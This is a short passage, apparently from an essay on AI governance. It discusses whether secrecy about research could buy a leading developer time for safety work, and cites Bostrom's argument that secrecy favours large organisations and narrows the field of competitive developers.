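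Secrecy could therefore give a leader that chose to pause more time for safety work, even if secrecy by itself hardly slowed the frontier. It would also favour large organisations. Bostrom argues that a group's chance of winning rises more than in proportion to its size when every developer has to make all the discoveries itself, but only roughly in proportion when discoveries are public and the winner just has to add the last one. A secrecy rule might thus leave fewer developers with a realistic chance of building the most advanced systems.
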